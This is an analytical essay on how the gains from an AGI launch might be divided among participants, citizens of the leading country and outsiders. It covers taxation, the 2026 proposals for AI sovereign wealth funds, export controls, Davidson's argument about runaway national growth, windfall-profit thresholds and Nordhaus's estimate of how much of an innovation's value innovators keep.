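# Who gains from AGI: national advantage, windfall profits, glory and the timing of the launch

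## Who could benefit from an AGI launch, and in what ways

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. If a company or a state builds it, the gains could be very large and unevenly shared, and a few people may get things that nobody else gets. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) raises this possibility briefly in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He suggests that citizens of the country that leads the way to AGI might benefit more than other people, and that those who take a direct part in a successful launch might gain "disproportionate profits and glory". He adds that who benefits, and how, may be correlated with when AGI is launched, but he treats the subject as outside the scope of his paper.

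In the paper, Bostrom asks when a launch would best serve the people now alive. He weighs the probability that the launch kills everyone, which falls as safety work proceeds, against the 170,000 deaths that occur each day before the launch. For most of the paper he treats the world's population as a whole, and he considers differences between people only in a late section on distribution. The old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, because they have less to lose, and because the old and the sick cannot wait long for better odds. The paragraph about citizens and participants comes at the end of that section, almost as an afterthought.

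The differences between people that Bostrom first analyses in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concern their lives before the launch, namely how soon they would otherwise die and how well they live in the meantime. After a successful launch, everyone in his models has the same low death rate, whether or not they own part of the developer. Unequal shares would add a difference in what people receive after the launch. In a note at the start of the forum version, Bostrom warns that anyone looking for the best launch date all things considered would have to take other important factors into account.

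### Participants, citizens and outsiders

Bostrom declines to define AGI and superintelligence exactly, since his argument does not depend on where the line between them falls. In a fuller account from an earlier paper, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagine cheap, generally intelligent machines that could substitute for almost all human labour, including scientific research and invention. The exception is work that customers specifically want a human to do, such as making things by hand. Superintelligence is general AI well beyond this level, with cognitive abilities that greatly exceed those of humans.

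A launch here means the full deployment of AGI, treated for simplicity as one event with one date. Bostrom does the same, though he acknowledges that the real process may be a long series of advances and partial deployments. He expects his conclusions to carry over. The simplification is probably a bigger problem for studying how gains are divided than for his averages, because people who get access a year before everyone else could use that year to buy up assets or entrench themselves. Having AGI is also different from launching it, since a developer might spend months testing a working system before deploying it at scale.

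Participants are the founders, staff, investors and responsible officials who directly take part in a successful launch. The leading country is the home country of the developer that launches first. Outsiders are people who are neither participants nor citizens of the leading country. Even if China or India led, more than four people in five would be outsiders.

These groups overlap, and their boundaries are not sharp. A founder may also be a citizen of the leading country, while an engineer working there on a visa is a participant but not a citizen. A retired bus driver in a distant country is an outsider in most respects, since she did nothing to bring the launch about and may not know that the developer exists. But if her pension fund owns shares in the developer and passes its returns on to members, she gains when the shares rise. A bookkeeper in the leading country who owns no shares,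 and whose job the new machines take over, belongs to a favoured group but could still end up with less money than the bus driver. Membership of a group makes a large share more or less likely, but does not guarantee it or rule it out.

### What there is to gain

If Bostrom's assumptions about medicine hold, the biggest gain from AGI is longer life. He supposes that rejuvenation treatments could keep everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a developed country, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, compared with an average of 40 remaining years today. A health service can treat one more patient without taking the benefit away from earlier patients, so this gain can spread to everyone as fast as clinics and drug factories allow.

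When goods and services become cheaper, anyone who can afford them at the lower price gains, and no authority has to decide each person's share. But people who still can't afford them don't gain this way. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) observe in *Democratising AI* that companies that speak of opening AI to all generally still charge for their more powerful tools.

Profit and tax revenue can be divided more exactly than anything else on the list. A company can split its profit among shareholders and staff, or give it away. Windfall profits are profits so large that it makes sense to measure them against the world's yearly output. A government taxes the profits and incomes that the launch creates and chooses whom to spend the money on, ordinarily mostly its own residents.

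Political and military power is harder to share out. A constitution can spread votes, seats and vetoes widely, but countries cannot all have military superiority over one another. Bostrom and colleagues think that the typical person's appetite for power levels off quickly. Most people, they write, would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of power over none. The expected number of lives is one in both cases, so the preference shows how little they value power over the other nine. That seems right about most people, but it may not be right about those who end up running an AGI project or a great power, whose appetites are the ones that would count.

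People could also gain glory, meaning lasting public recognition for having brought about the launch. Several people can share it, though each may stand out less as the list grows. Unlike shares, which a founder can sign over to a charity, glory cannot be transferred.

Any of these kinds of gain can contribute to national advantage, which is how much more citizens of the leading country gain from a launch than citizens of other countries do. A new treatment that reaches patients at home and abroad in the same week, and is worth the same to both, adds nothing to national advantage, however many lives it saves. If citizens of the leading country gain 100 each on some scale and everyone else gains 90, the national advantage is 10, even though outsiders also do very well.

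People can benefit from an AI system without having access to it. Seger and colleagues distinguish four things that people conflate when they talk of "democratising" AI: letting more people use it, letting more people help develop it, sharing its profits more widely, and giving more people a say in how it is governed. Their example is an AI system for discovering drugs. Few people need to operate one, mainly pharmaceutical researchers, and someone could easily use it to find new toxins for chemical weapons. A community could therefore restrict the system to designated users and still make the resulting medicines available to anyone in need. Patients would get the full medical benefit without access to the system, whether or not they also had a share of the profits or a vote on the rules.

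### Being cured and being first

Calling any of these things a gain for someone is a claim about her prudential interest, meaning what is best for her own life, leaving aside what she owes to others. Philosophers use "well-being" for much the same idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes it as what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is merely useful to her, and sorts theories of it into hedonist theories, desire theories and objective lists. These theories hardly differ on whether a cure for a painful disease is a gain, but they do differ on glory. A hedonist will count fame only for the pleasure it brings. Fame can count on a desire theory because the person wants it, perhaps even if she dies before it comes. It counts on an objective list theory if the list includes recognition.

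Bostrom's treatment of profit is slightly inconsistent. In a footnote he lists glory, profit and influence as "idiosyncratic reasons" for speeding up the creation of AGI, alongside love for a grandchild and misunderstanding one's own interests. He lists these to explain why people's stated preferences may differ from what is narrowly prudent for them. But profit is an ordinary benefit to the person who receives it. An investor with a large stake who wants an early launch for the money can be acting prudently if the extra money is worth the extra risk to her life.

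He also allows for a wider sense of prudential interest that includes the welfare of people one strongly cares about. In this sense, an old man who would himself benefit most from an early launch may prefer a somewhat later one for his grandchildren's sake. The narrow sense is more useful for comparing shares, because the wide one counts the same gain once for the person who receives it and again for everyone who loves that person.

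Gains also differ in whether one person's share reduces another's. A satiable preference is one that finite resources can satisfy almost completely. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for every person on Earth, paid for with 5% of world output. For the 2018 population of 7.6 billion, that would require world output of about $6 quadrillion a year, 50 to 75 times the 2017 figure, depending on how one compares prices between countries. That is only about six doublings, and they expect AGI to make doublings come much faster. In a world that rich, the holders of the other 95% would hardly notice the expense.

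Harry Brighouse's *More on Positional Goods* (2004), summarising a paper he wrote with Adam Swift, defines positional goods as those whose absolute value to their possessors depends on the possessors' place in the distribution. Rank is the clearest example. According to *Priority and Position*, this definition implies that the only way to raise the value of smaller shares is to reduce larger ones. Growth does not help, because it increases the total without changing anyone's place.

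One of Bostrom's hopes for superintelligence is a treatment that regrows the neurons lost to Alzheimer's disease. A patient who received it would benefit just as much if a million other people received it too. Doses may be scarce at first, and having a million people ahead of her in the queue would do her real harm, but more production would solve that. Only one team can be the first to launch AGI, however, and no increase in production can change that. If a rival had launched an hour earlier, the team would have the same system and the same skills, but it would not be first.

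Many goods fall between these cases. The philosopher Devon Cass says that the value of a positional good depends "at least in part" on how much of it others have, and money and power are positional only in part. Profit that pays for a participant's food, doctors and travel is worth the same to her whatever her neighbours earn, but if she wants to outbid them for the only house on the headland, its value depends on how much they can bid. Similarly, the value of a country's power to keep order within its borders does not depend on its rivals, while its power to get its way abroad depends almost wholly on how strong it is compared with them.

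Some wants are neither satiable nor positional. A person might want as many planets as possible left as wilderness, never be satisfied by any finite number, and not care whether anyone else owns more. Ordinary wants may also not level off as neatly as the guaranteed income calculation requires, since people in rich countries live far better than their great-grandparents did and still want more. Even so, abundance could plausibly make disputes over medicine or basic income much less intense, though it would not ease a dispute over who came first.

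### Who, how and when

Three questions about the gains from AGI are easy to confuse. The example of a nurse in Peru, which we assume is not the leading country, can help distinguish them.

One question is whether a nurse outside the leading country would gain anything from the launch, and how much compared with a nurse in that country or an engineer at the developer. Bostrom and colleagues describe two ways a transition to superintelligence could change such comparisons. In "concentration", wealth or influence becomes more unequal, and in the extreme case one nation, organisation or individual owns everything. In "permutation", future wealth depends less on present wealth, so people's relative positions change. The nurse could fare badly under concentration and might, with luck, fare well under permutation. Bostrom and colleagues claim only that extreme versions of both are more likely with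 advanced AI than without it, not that either will happen.

Suppose an AGI launch is worth $5,000 a year to someone. She might gain that amount because medicines cost less, because her pension fund holds the right shares, or because a foreign government sends a grant. How secure the gain is depends on its source. The foreign legislature, for example, can quickly cancel the grant, and she has no vote in that country.

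Whether her father, who is 75, benefits depends on when the launch happens. He will probably be alive to have the treatments if it comes in five years and succeeds, but almost certainly not if it comes in thirty, however generously the benefits are shared.

The launch date can change how the gains from AGI are divided, because a delay gives other developers time to catch up and may alter which country leads and by how much. People who expect a large share from an early launch also have a reason to press for one, and some of them will be in a position to bring it about.

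## National advantage: how citizens of the leading country could gain more

Citizens of the leading country will gain more than foreigners if some of the benefits of a launch stay at home or arrive there first. A government can arrange this by taxing the developer or restricting exports. It can also happen without a plan, since investors often prefer companies from their own country and a developer's staff mostly spend their salaries near the office.

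### Taxing the developer

At the current US corporate tax rate of 21%, a developer with taxable profits of $1 trillion a year would owe $210 billion, or about $600 for each person in the United States. But AI companies can avoid tax by transferring their intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries, as Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. The profits then appear on the affiliates' books, and the leading country may collect little more tax than other countries do.

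Even a tax that works may mostly replace revenue that the government has lost. Taxes on labour are governments' largest source of income, and AGI could sharply reduce the share of income that goes to workers. Irwin and colleagues cite a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that labour taxes can raise as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and ε is an elasticity that governs how much labour income there is to tax. If ε is 0.5 and capital's share rises from 40% to 90%, the ceiling on labour tax revenue falls from 46% of GDP to just under 10%. GDP would have to grow almost fivefold for labour taxes to be able to raise as much as before. Other countries would have the same problem and no giant developer to tax, so the leading country could be better off than them and still be short of money.

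Foreign governments can also raise money from AI by taxing its use. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on tokens, the small pieces of text that companies count to measure and bill the use of language models. With a 10% token tax, $1 of usage would yield 10 cents for the government of the country where the consumer used the model, wherever the developer's computers are. Kenya, for example, could raise money from a Californian company's sales there. But the countries with the leading developers might try to block such taxes, and a small country that depends on their models would find it hard to resist that pressure.

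### Public funds that pay citizens

Tax revenue goes into the general budget, while a sovereign wealth fund owns shares or other assets on behalf of the public and can send people money from the returns. Two American proposals from 2026 would set up such a fund for AI, and neither would pay anyone abroad.

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in the US Senate on 18 June. It would make large AI companies pay a one-time 50% tax in newly issued shares. Under the Senate text, a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, and an investor who had owned 10% of the company would end up with 5%. If the company later issued shares to its staff or to new investors, it would have to issue more to the government.

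The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off the AI part. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company could not avoid the tax by moving offshore if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders stayed the same.

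Each year the fund could pay out 5% of its average market value. The money would fund direct payments to "the American people" as well as health care, education, housing and a healthy environment. In a press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion at current share prices and promises more than $1,000 for everyone in America to start with. A 5% payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 per resident. The fund itself would hold only about $20,000 per resident. Norway's oil fund holds more than $390,000 per citizen, according to the magazine Prospect.

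Sanders argues in the bill's opening findings that AI is built on the collective knowledge of humanity and that its wealth "must benefit humanity", yet a nurse in Peru would get nothing. Perhaps a legislature is entitled to favour the people it represents, but the findings contain no argument for that. It is also not quite clear who within the United States would qualify, so Congress would have to decide. The bill refers both to the American people and to "every man, woman and child in the United States", and a foreign engineer living in California fits the second description better than the first.

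The fund would also add less to national advantage than its size suggests. Most of the shares it took would probably have belonged to Americans already, and moving money from one American to another does not change their average gain. If Americans own 80% of the companies, $5.6 trillion of the $7 trillion comes from them and $1.4 trillion from foreign shareholders, who would lose half their stakes and receive no payments. Only the $1.4 trillion, about $4,000 per resident, raises the average American's gain relative to everyone else's. The other $5.6 trillion is redistributed within the country, which matters a great deal to Americans who own no shares.

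OpenAI made the other proposal in an April 2026 policy paper. The central passage, quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, calls for a Public Wealth Fund that "provides every citizen", including those who own no investments, with a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would buy long-term assets in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI leaves open how to finance it, as The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* notes. The paper is mostly about the United States. It adds that the solutions "must ultimately be global", but offers no mechanism for paying foreigners. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas "early and exploratory", so it may be unfair to scrutinize the details too closely.

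Gardels reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, earlier suggested that companies above a certain size hand over 2.5% of their market value in shares every year. By July 2026, OpenAI was reportedly discussing giving the US government a one-off 5% stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, calculate that 5% of six leading companies would be worth about $800 billion. If the government emptied the fund by selling the shares over ten years while they rose by 10% a year, it would collect about $1.4 trillion, or roughly $400 per American per year.

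Sanders's bill has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Still, the US government already buys shares in companies that matter to AI. It paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the chip maker Intel in August 2025. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* values the stake at $61 billion at its peak and about $41 billion after a few weeks of falling prices. The remaining gain of $32 billion is less than $100 per American, and the government has not paid any of it to citizens. When TIME asked President Trump about similar stakes in OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

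The fall in Intel's price shows the risk of payments that depend on share prices. Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. The Treasury would indeed have paid nothing for its shares, but households that had come to rely on the payments would see them shrink, probably during a slump, when they could least afford it. It is also unclear where the cash would come from, because a company that reinvests all its profits pays no dividends, and the bill's rules on payments do not require the fund to sell shares.

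Public ownership could also change how the government treats the developers. The writer in Prospect argues that a government with hundreds of billions in AI shares would be reluctant to regulate the companies strictly, and that Altman may see 5% as a bargain if it also encourages a ban on Chinese competitors. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects to Sanders's bill for nearly the opposite reason, that officials would use the shares to pursue political agendas that harm the companies. Both dangers seem real, and which is worse probably depends on who appoints the people voting the shares. The Prospect worry matters more for foreigners, because a state that shares in its developer's profits has a reason to protect those profits against cheaper products from abroad.

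### Shares and jobs at home

Shareholders benefit without a new law. If Americans own most of a US developer, they get most of the rise in its value. But the gain is divided very unevenly among Americans, because the richest 10% own 93% of all US-held shares, according to the figure Gardels gives.

Foreign ownership weakens the connection between where a developer is based and who profits from it. Norway's oil fund invests in thousands of companies around the world, and a Norwegian could gain more from an American launch through that fund than many Americans do through their own savings. Ordinary foreign investors have had few ways to buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic while both were private. A stock market listing makes this much easier, and a policy of deliberately opening investment to people worldwide would make it easier still.

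The developer also spends money near its offices and data centres. It hires engineers, who hire builders and eat in restaurants. Irwin and colleagues cite a White House report that AI investment raised US GDP by 1.3% in the first half of 2025. Some of that investment went to foreign equipment suppliers. The jobs may not last, because AGI would by definition be able to do most of the engineers' work, and a data centre needs far fewer people to run than to build.

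Workers elsewhere in the leading country could lose more than these local jobs bring in. US workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect. Sanders's $350 billion a year would cover about 3% of that. If AGI reduced total pay by a tenth, the payments would replace less than a third of the loss. Workers abroad might lose just as much and receive no payments. Americans would then have a national advantage of $1,000 a year but still be poorer than before, unless cheaper goods made up the difference.

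### Early access, export bans and bargaining power

A developer might release AGI at home first, or its government might forbid it to sell abroad. Domestic companies would then have months or years to cut their costs and take customers from foreign competitors. Even without a ban, some countries would probably get access later than others. Irwin and colleagues describe a "Compute North" of rich countries with priority access to advanced AI chips and legal authority over them, and a "Compute South" that has to rent computing power.

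Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers a US ban on selling AI services abroad. American companies would lose much of their revenue, and Chinese competitors might take their foreign customers. The ban would make the United States poorer, but it might increase the country's share of world output because other countries would have fewer American inventions to copy.

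Gaining more than foreigners is a different goal from gaining as much as possible, and national advantage measures only the first. In the earlier example, citizens gain 100 each and foreigners gain 90. If an export ban reduces the citizens' gain to 95 and the foreigners' to 60, national advantage rises from 10 to 35, although everyone is worse off than without the ban. A citizen who cares only about medicine, comfort and a long life should oppose the ban. It would appeal to someone who wants power over other countries, or who fears what those countries would do with AGI of their own.

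Instead of imposing a ban, the leading country could threaten one to get better terms. Davidson argues that a country that could manage without trade would be in a strong position to negotiate with partners that could not. It might ask for cheaper minerals or lower tariffs, either of which would benefit its citizens.

Military superiority would add to the leading country's advantage. In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one critic suggests that over the last century a 20-year lead in military technology has arguably been enough for a small country to beat a large one. If AGI made progress 100 times faster, a six-month lead would equal about 50 years of progress at the old pace. This estimate is rough, and it assumes that weapons factories can keep up with the designers. It isn't obvious how much ordinary citizens would benefit. They would pay for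 the weapons, and a frightened rival would have more reason to attack their country than any other.

### How the gains spread abroad

How much foreign users gain from a service depends on its price. Suppose an AI service costs $10 to provide and saves a German factory $100. A developer with no competitors could charge $95, keeping $85 and leaving the factory $5. If competition pushes the price down to $12, the developer keeps $2 and the factory gains $88. The total benefit is $90 in both cases, but competition shifts $83 of it from the developer's country to Germany.

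Davidson expects such trade to be very large, because AGI supplies thinking, while most of the world's workers, machines and raw materials are outside the United States. American AI might tell German workers how to turn an existing car plant into a robot factory. If several American companies competed for the work, the plant's German owners could capture most of the gains. The robots would be in Germany, where they could build more robots and the government could tax the output. Davidson acknowledges that American owners might still take much of the profit, particularly if they used it to buy up the factories.

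Rivals can also copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the 20th century by adopting existing technology. Davidson's more recent example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose developers copied and improved on American training techniques. He thinks that just by announcing its o1 model, with a graph of how performance rose with computing power, OpenAI made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Selling products makes copying even easier, because foreign engineers can take a robot apart or train their own AI models on the outputs of a rented one.

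Poor countries may be less able to benefit from this. Many have grown by selling cheap labour, first in clothing factories and more recently in call centres. If a machine answers calls for less than the lowest-paid worker will accept, companies have no reason to send the work abroad. They might bring it home or buy the service from the developer. The callers and the companies gain, but the country that did the work loses export income and may also lose a way out of poverty that other countries used. Cheaper medicines and schooling could partly compensate its people, though somebody still has to pay for them.

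Economists have not settled how much AI will affect income gaps. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026), Korinek and Stiglitz (2019) showed that when AI replaces workers, the effect on wages and inequality depends on how easily machines can substitute for people and on how governments respond. The paper also cites Cazzaniga and colleagues (2024) and Gmyrek and colleagues (2025), who find that countries at different income levels differ sharply in how many jobs AI could affect and how ready they are to use it. These findings measure what AI could technically do and do not predict who will lose a job or how much poorer a country will become.

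Global estimates are hardly firmer. Those in the White House report that Irwin and colleagues cite put AI's effect on global GDP anywhere from 1% to 45%. Given that range, a precise figure for the gap between countries would deserve little trust. The concentration of developers is better established. Irwin and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI as American-owned and DeepSeek and Alibaba as Chinese-owned, and they place even the second-rank companies, such as France's Mistral, in wealthy countries. Any national advantage from hosting a developer is therefore very likely to go to a country that is already rich or powerful.

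### Could a lead become permanent?

Countries that fell behind have often caught up. Davidson asks whether AGI could end that pattern and let the leading country eventually produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions speculative and tentative.

His argument starts from the difference between exponential growth and something faster. If the US economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at 3% a year, it will still be eight times the size in a century. But with AGI, a country could use its output to make more robots and more AI, which would be extra labour, which would produce more output, and so on. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

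Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment equals k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose one country's economy starts out twice as large as another's, and k is such that the larger country's output would become infinite after 100 years. The larger economy would be three times the size of the smaller one after 50 years, 11 times after 90 years and about 100 times after 99 years. No real economy can become infinite, so the equation can hold only until growth meets physical limits. Davidson thinks those limits may allow output to double in weeks. For the leader to pull so far ahead, output would need to double at least every couple of years, whereas recently it has doubled every 30 years or so. As he notes, most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.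 If they are right, the leader could not become permanently dominant in this way.

Trade complicates the argument even if growth does accelerate. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the other three quarters traded among themselves, their larger economy would outgrow it. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the US could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the US about 70%. (The eightfold rise must apply to the ratio of US output to everyone else's, which would go from 25:75 to 200:75, since eight times 25% is more than the whole world produces.) The US and its allies together already produce more than half.

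But no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and if trade stopped, the United States would have to work out how to build them. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of the remaining world output, and if its economy was doubling every year, it would recover quickly. It could also avoid any fall in output by reducing trade gradually.

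Copying worries Davidson more, and he is most uncertain about it. Stopping it would take a large, coordinated effort by a government willing to forbid profitable sales, and American companies would resist. He thinks the most likely case is a US-led alliance that extends its current export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in the leading country might also try.

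The LessWrong critic, who calls the forecast *AI 2027* "my extremely unconfident best guess", thinks Davidson overrates copying. If a country is progressing at 100 times the normal speed and foreign engineers need a year to reverse-engineer its latest robot, the robot will be a century out of date by the time they finish. Davidson replies that the engineers would have AI too, so copying should speed up as much as inventing does. The critic answers that this holds only if their AI is about as good as the leader's, and that a model six months behind could be far worse. Davidson largely accepts this, but he still expects the lagging countries to get equally good AI once the burst of software progress ends, and they could then catch up if building the new factories takes many years.

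By the end, Davidson and his critic disagree mostly about how fast machinery can multiply. The critic thinks it quite possible that the leader could hold over half of the world's useful machinery within six months, and Davidson doubts that it will multiply so fast. In an appendix to his essay, he calculates that a company that bought $1 trillion of machinery and doubled it every month for nine months would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. At one doubling a year, the rate he originally estimated for the period just after AGI, it would have about $1.7 trillion after the same nine months. He has since added that software progress after AGI might make much faster doubling plausible, though nobody has seen a robot factory reproduce itself in either a month or a year.

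Davidson's essay describes another way a lead could become permanent, which is by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country produced 90% of world output for a decade or two and claimed 90% of the solar system's energy and materials in that time, other countries would have little left to claim once their technology caught up. The country's lead would then be permanent, provided its claims held. It is much less clear whether a country with 60% of world output could take nearly everything, since the others would see what was coming and could launch spacecraft of their own.

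If world output rose a hundredfold and the United States had 99% of it, the rest of the world would still have about a third more than it has today. People there might eat at least as well as they do now and have far better medicine. But they would be unable to defend what they had, and would depend indefinitely on the leading country's goodwill. That seems a worse problem than the income gap.

### If the elite keeps the gains

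The leading country can gain a great deal from AGI while most of its citizens gain little. For example, a country of 100 million people might gain $10 trillion a year from a launch, or $100,000 per citizen. If its ruler and a thousand associates keep 99%, $1,000 is left for each of the others. Foreigners might gain $2,000 each, because the country's state-owned developer sells them cheap services that the ruler restricts at home for fear of dissent. The citizens' national advantage would then be $98,000 a year measured by averages, but minus $1,000 measured by the median, the gain of the person in the middle. The median is more representative here because nearly every citizen gains less than a foreigner does.

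Workers in a leading country have missed out on its gains before, though less severely than they might after AGI. Britain led the industrial revolution, yet real wages there stagnated from about 1790 to 1830 while output per worker rose quickly, a period economic historians call Engels' pause. Hand-weavers, for example, gained little in those years. Their grandchildren did better, partly because employers still needed workers and workers could bargain, but employers might not need workers after AGI.

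Governments might not need them either. Irwin and colleagues compare this to states that live off oil, which depend little on their citizens' work and so have less reason to look after them. They claim that most people in such states live in abject poverty, and name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for much public spending. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has put its oil revenues into a fund for the whole population. So a windfall does not have to impoverish citizens, but whether they get a share seems to depend heavily on how much power they have when it arrives.

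AGI could weaken citizens' power over their rulers in a way that oil could not. An oil-rich ruler still needs soldiers, police and clerks, who may refuse orders. Davidson describes a small group of coup plotters who could have obedient AI systems do that work. Irwin and colleagues argue that governments should therefore pass taxes on AI early, while they still have a reason to care what citizens want. An early law would at least get people used to payments that they would miss. Later rulers could still repeal it, and if their soldiers and tax collectors were machines, citizens would have little to threaten them with.

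## Windfall profits: their size, their recipients and promises to share them

Much of the money a government could tax or hand out after an AGI launch would start as a developer's profit. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) counts a company's profits as a windfall if they reach at least 1% of world output in one year, before income tax. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so the threshold is about $1.2 trillion. The paper found no company in history that had reached 1%. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output, and only Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, had passed 0.1%.

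The threshold is a percentage of world output, so it rises as the economy grows. If AGI made world output ten times as large, a company would need profits of $12 trillion to reach it. In a talk about the project, O'Keefe also describes a windfall as profits beyond what an AI developer could earn without a fundamental breakthrough such as AGI. Profits could fit that description and still fall below the threshold, for example if five developers all built AGI and competed so hard that none of them earned 1% of world output.

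### Profit, revenue and valuation

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 but an operating loss of $693 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Its reported loss before tax was $80.7 billion, mainly because it had raised money with notes that can turn into shares, and the notes rose in value as the company did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, prefers to call the company profitable because it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the same period. Anyone who writes a tax law or contract based on profits has to decide which of these figures to use.

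Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and by the end of the day the company was worth about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. That is almost 1.5% of annual world output, but a valuation reflects the profits investors expect over many years. Investors who want a 10% annual return would pay $1.75 trillion for a steady profit of $175 billion a year, which is only about 0.15% of world output. They would pay about the same for a 15% chance of $1.2 trillion a year and an 85% chance of nothing, so you can't tell from the share price alone which of these futures they have in mind.

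Profit also differs from the total benefit to society. In the earlier example of the German factory, the total benefit is $90 whether the developer keeps $85 of it or $2. Profit can even exceed the benefit. A developer whose system is slightly cheaper than human accountants could take over most of their work and earn a fortune, although its customers would save little and the accountants would lose their incomes.

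### What decides how much a developer keeps

A developer with fewer competitors can keep more of the windfall, and O'Keefe and colleagues give several reasons to expect few competitors. Serving one more customer costs an AI company little compared with developing the system, which favours large companies. A general system can also apply what it learns in one industry to another, so a company gains by combining many kinds of data and work. But if skills are hard to transfer, each industry may have its own monopoly. If future systems need less data, small companies will find it easier to enter the market.

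Copying limits how long a developer can profit from a lead. A developer six months ahead can charge a high price for six months, or longer if it improves its system as fast as others copy it. Its customers may also leave. Anthropic's five largest customers supply about a quarter of its revenue, and the company warns investors that large customers could cut their spending.

Much of the money from AGI may be spent on computing before it becomes profit. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts them at nearly $900 billion. If several companies could build AGI but chips were scarce,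 the chip makers and the owners of data centres might get the windfall. Amazon and Google would do well in either case, because they supply Anthropic with computing and also own shares in it.

Regulation can raise or lower profits. A price cap would reduce them, while a licensing rule that only the largest companies could afford would protect them. Competition law limits profits less than one might expect. As O'Keefe and colleagues explain, a company in the United States may lawfully hold a monopoly and charge monopoly prices, provided it does not use anticompetitive methods. The authorities could not break up a developer merely because its system was the best.

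### Nordhaus's estimate

Innovators have usually kept very little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that they keep about 2.2% of it. He studied American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001, and compared the cost savings from better technology with the part of those savings that companies kept as profit beyond a normal return on their capital. The rest of the savings went to customers through lower prices. He estimated that innovators keep about 7% of the savings at first, and that this share shrinks by about 20% a year as others catch up.

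A simplified formula shows how these two numbers produce such a small total. If an innovation saves the same amount every year, the innovator's share of its whole value is

a × r / (r + d)

where a is the share kept at first, d is the yearly rate at which that share shrinks, and r is the interest rate for comparing future money with present money. With a at 7%, d at 20% and r at 10%, the result is 2.3%, close to Nordhaus's figure.

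Even 2.2% of the value of AGI could be a windfall. Suppose AGI doubled world output to $240 trillion. If a single developer kept 2.2% of the extra $120 trillion, it would earn $2.6 trillion, or 1.1% of the new total, and just pass the threshold. Four equal competitors dividing the same sum would all fall far short. (This treats an average over an innovation's whole life as if it applied in every year. In the first years the share would be higher.)

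The developer of AGI could keep a smaller share of the value it creates than past innovators did, because competitors might use AI to copy its work. If that share shrank five times as fast as in Nordhaus's estimate, the developer would keep only 0.6% of the value overall.

An AGI developer could also keep much more. It might refuse to sell AGI and instead compete with its would-be customers in many industries at once, whereas the inventor of a better loom could not run every clothing business in the country. The system might also design its own successor before anyone had copied the current version. If the developer kept half the savings at first, and its share then shrank at the usual 20% a year, it would end up with about 17% of the total value. Nordhaus's figure is an average over many innovations, most of them small, so it is a weak guide to the most extreme case, but it does show that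 huge benefits to society need not mean huge profits.

### Who owns Anthropic and OpenAI

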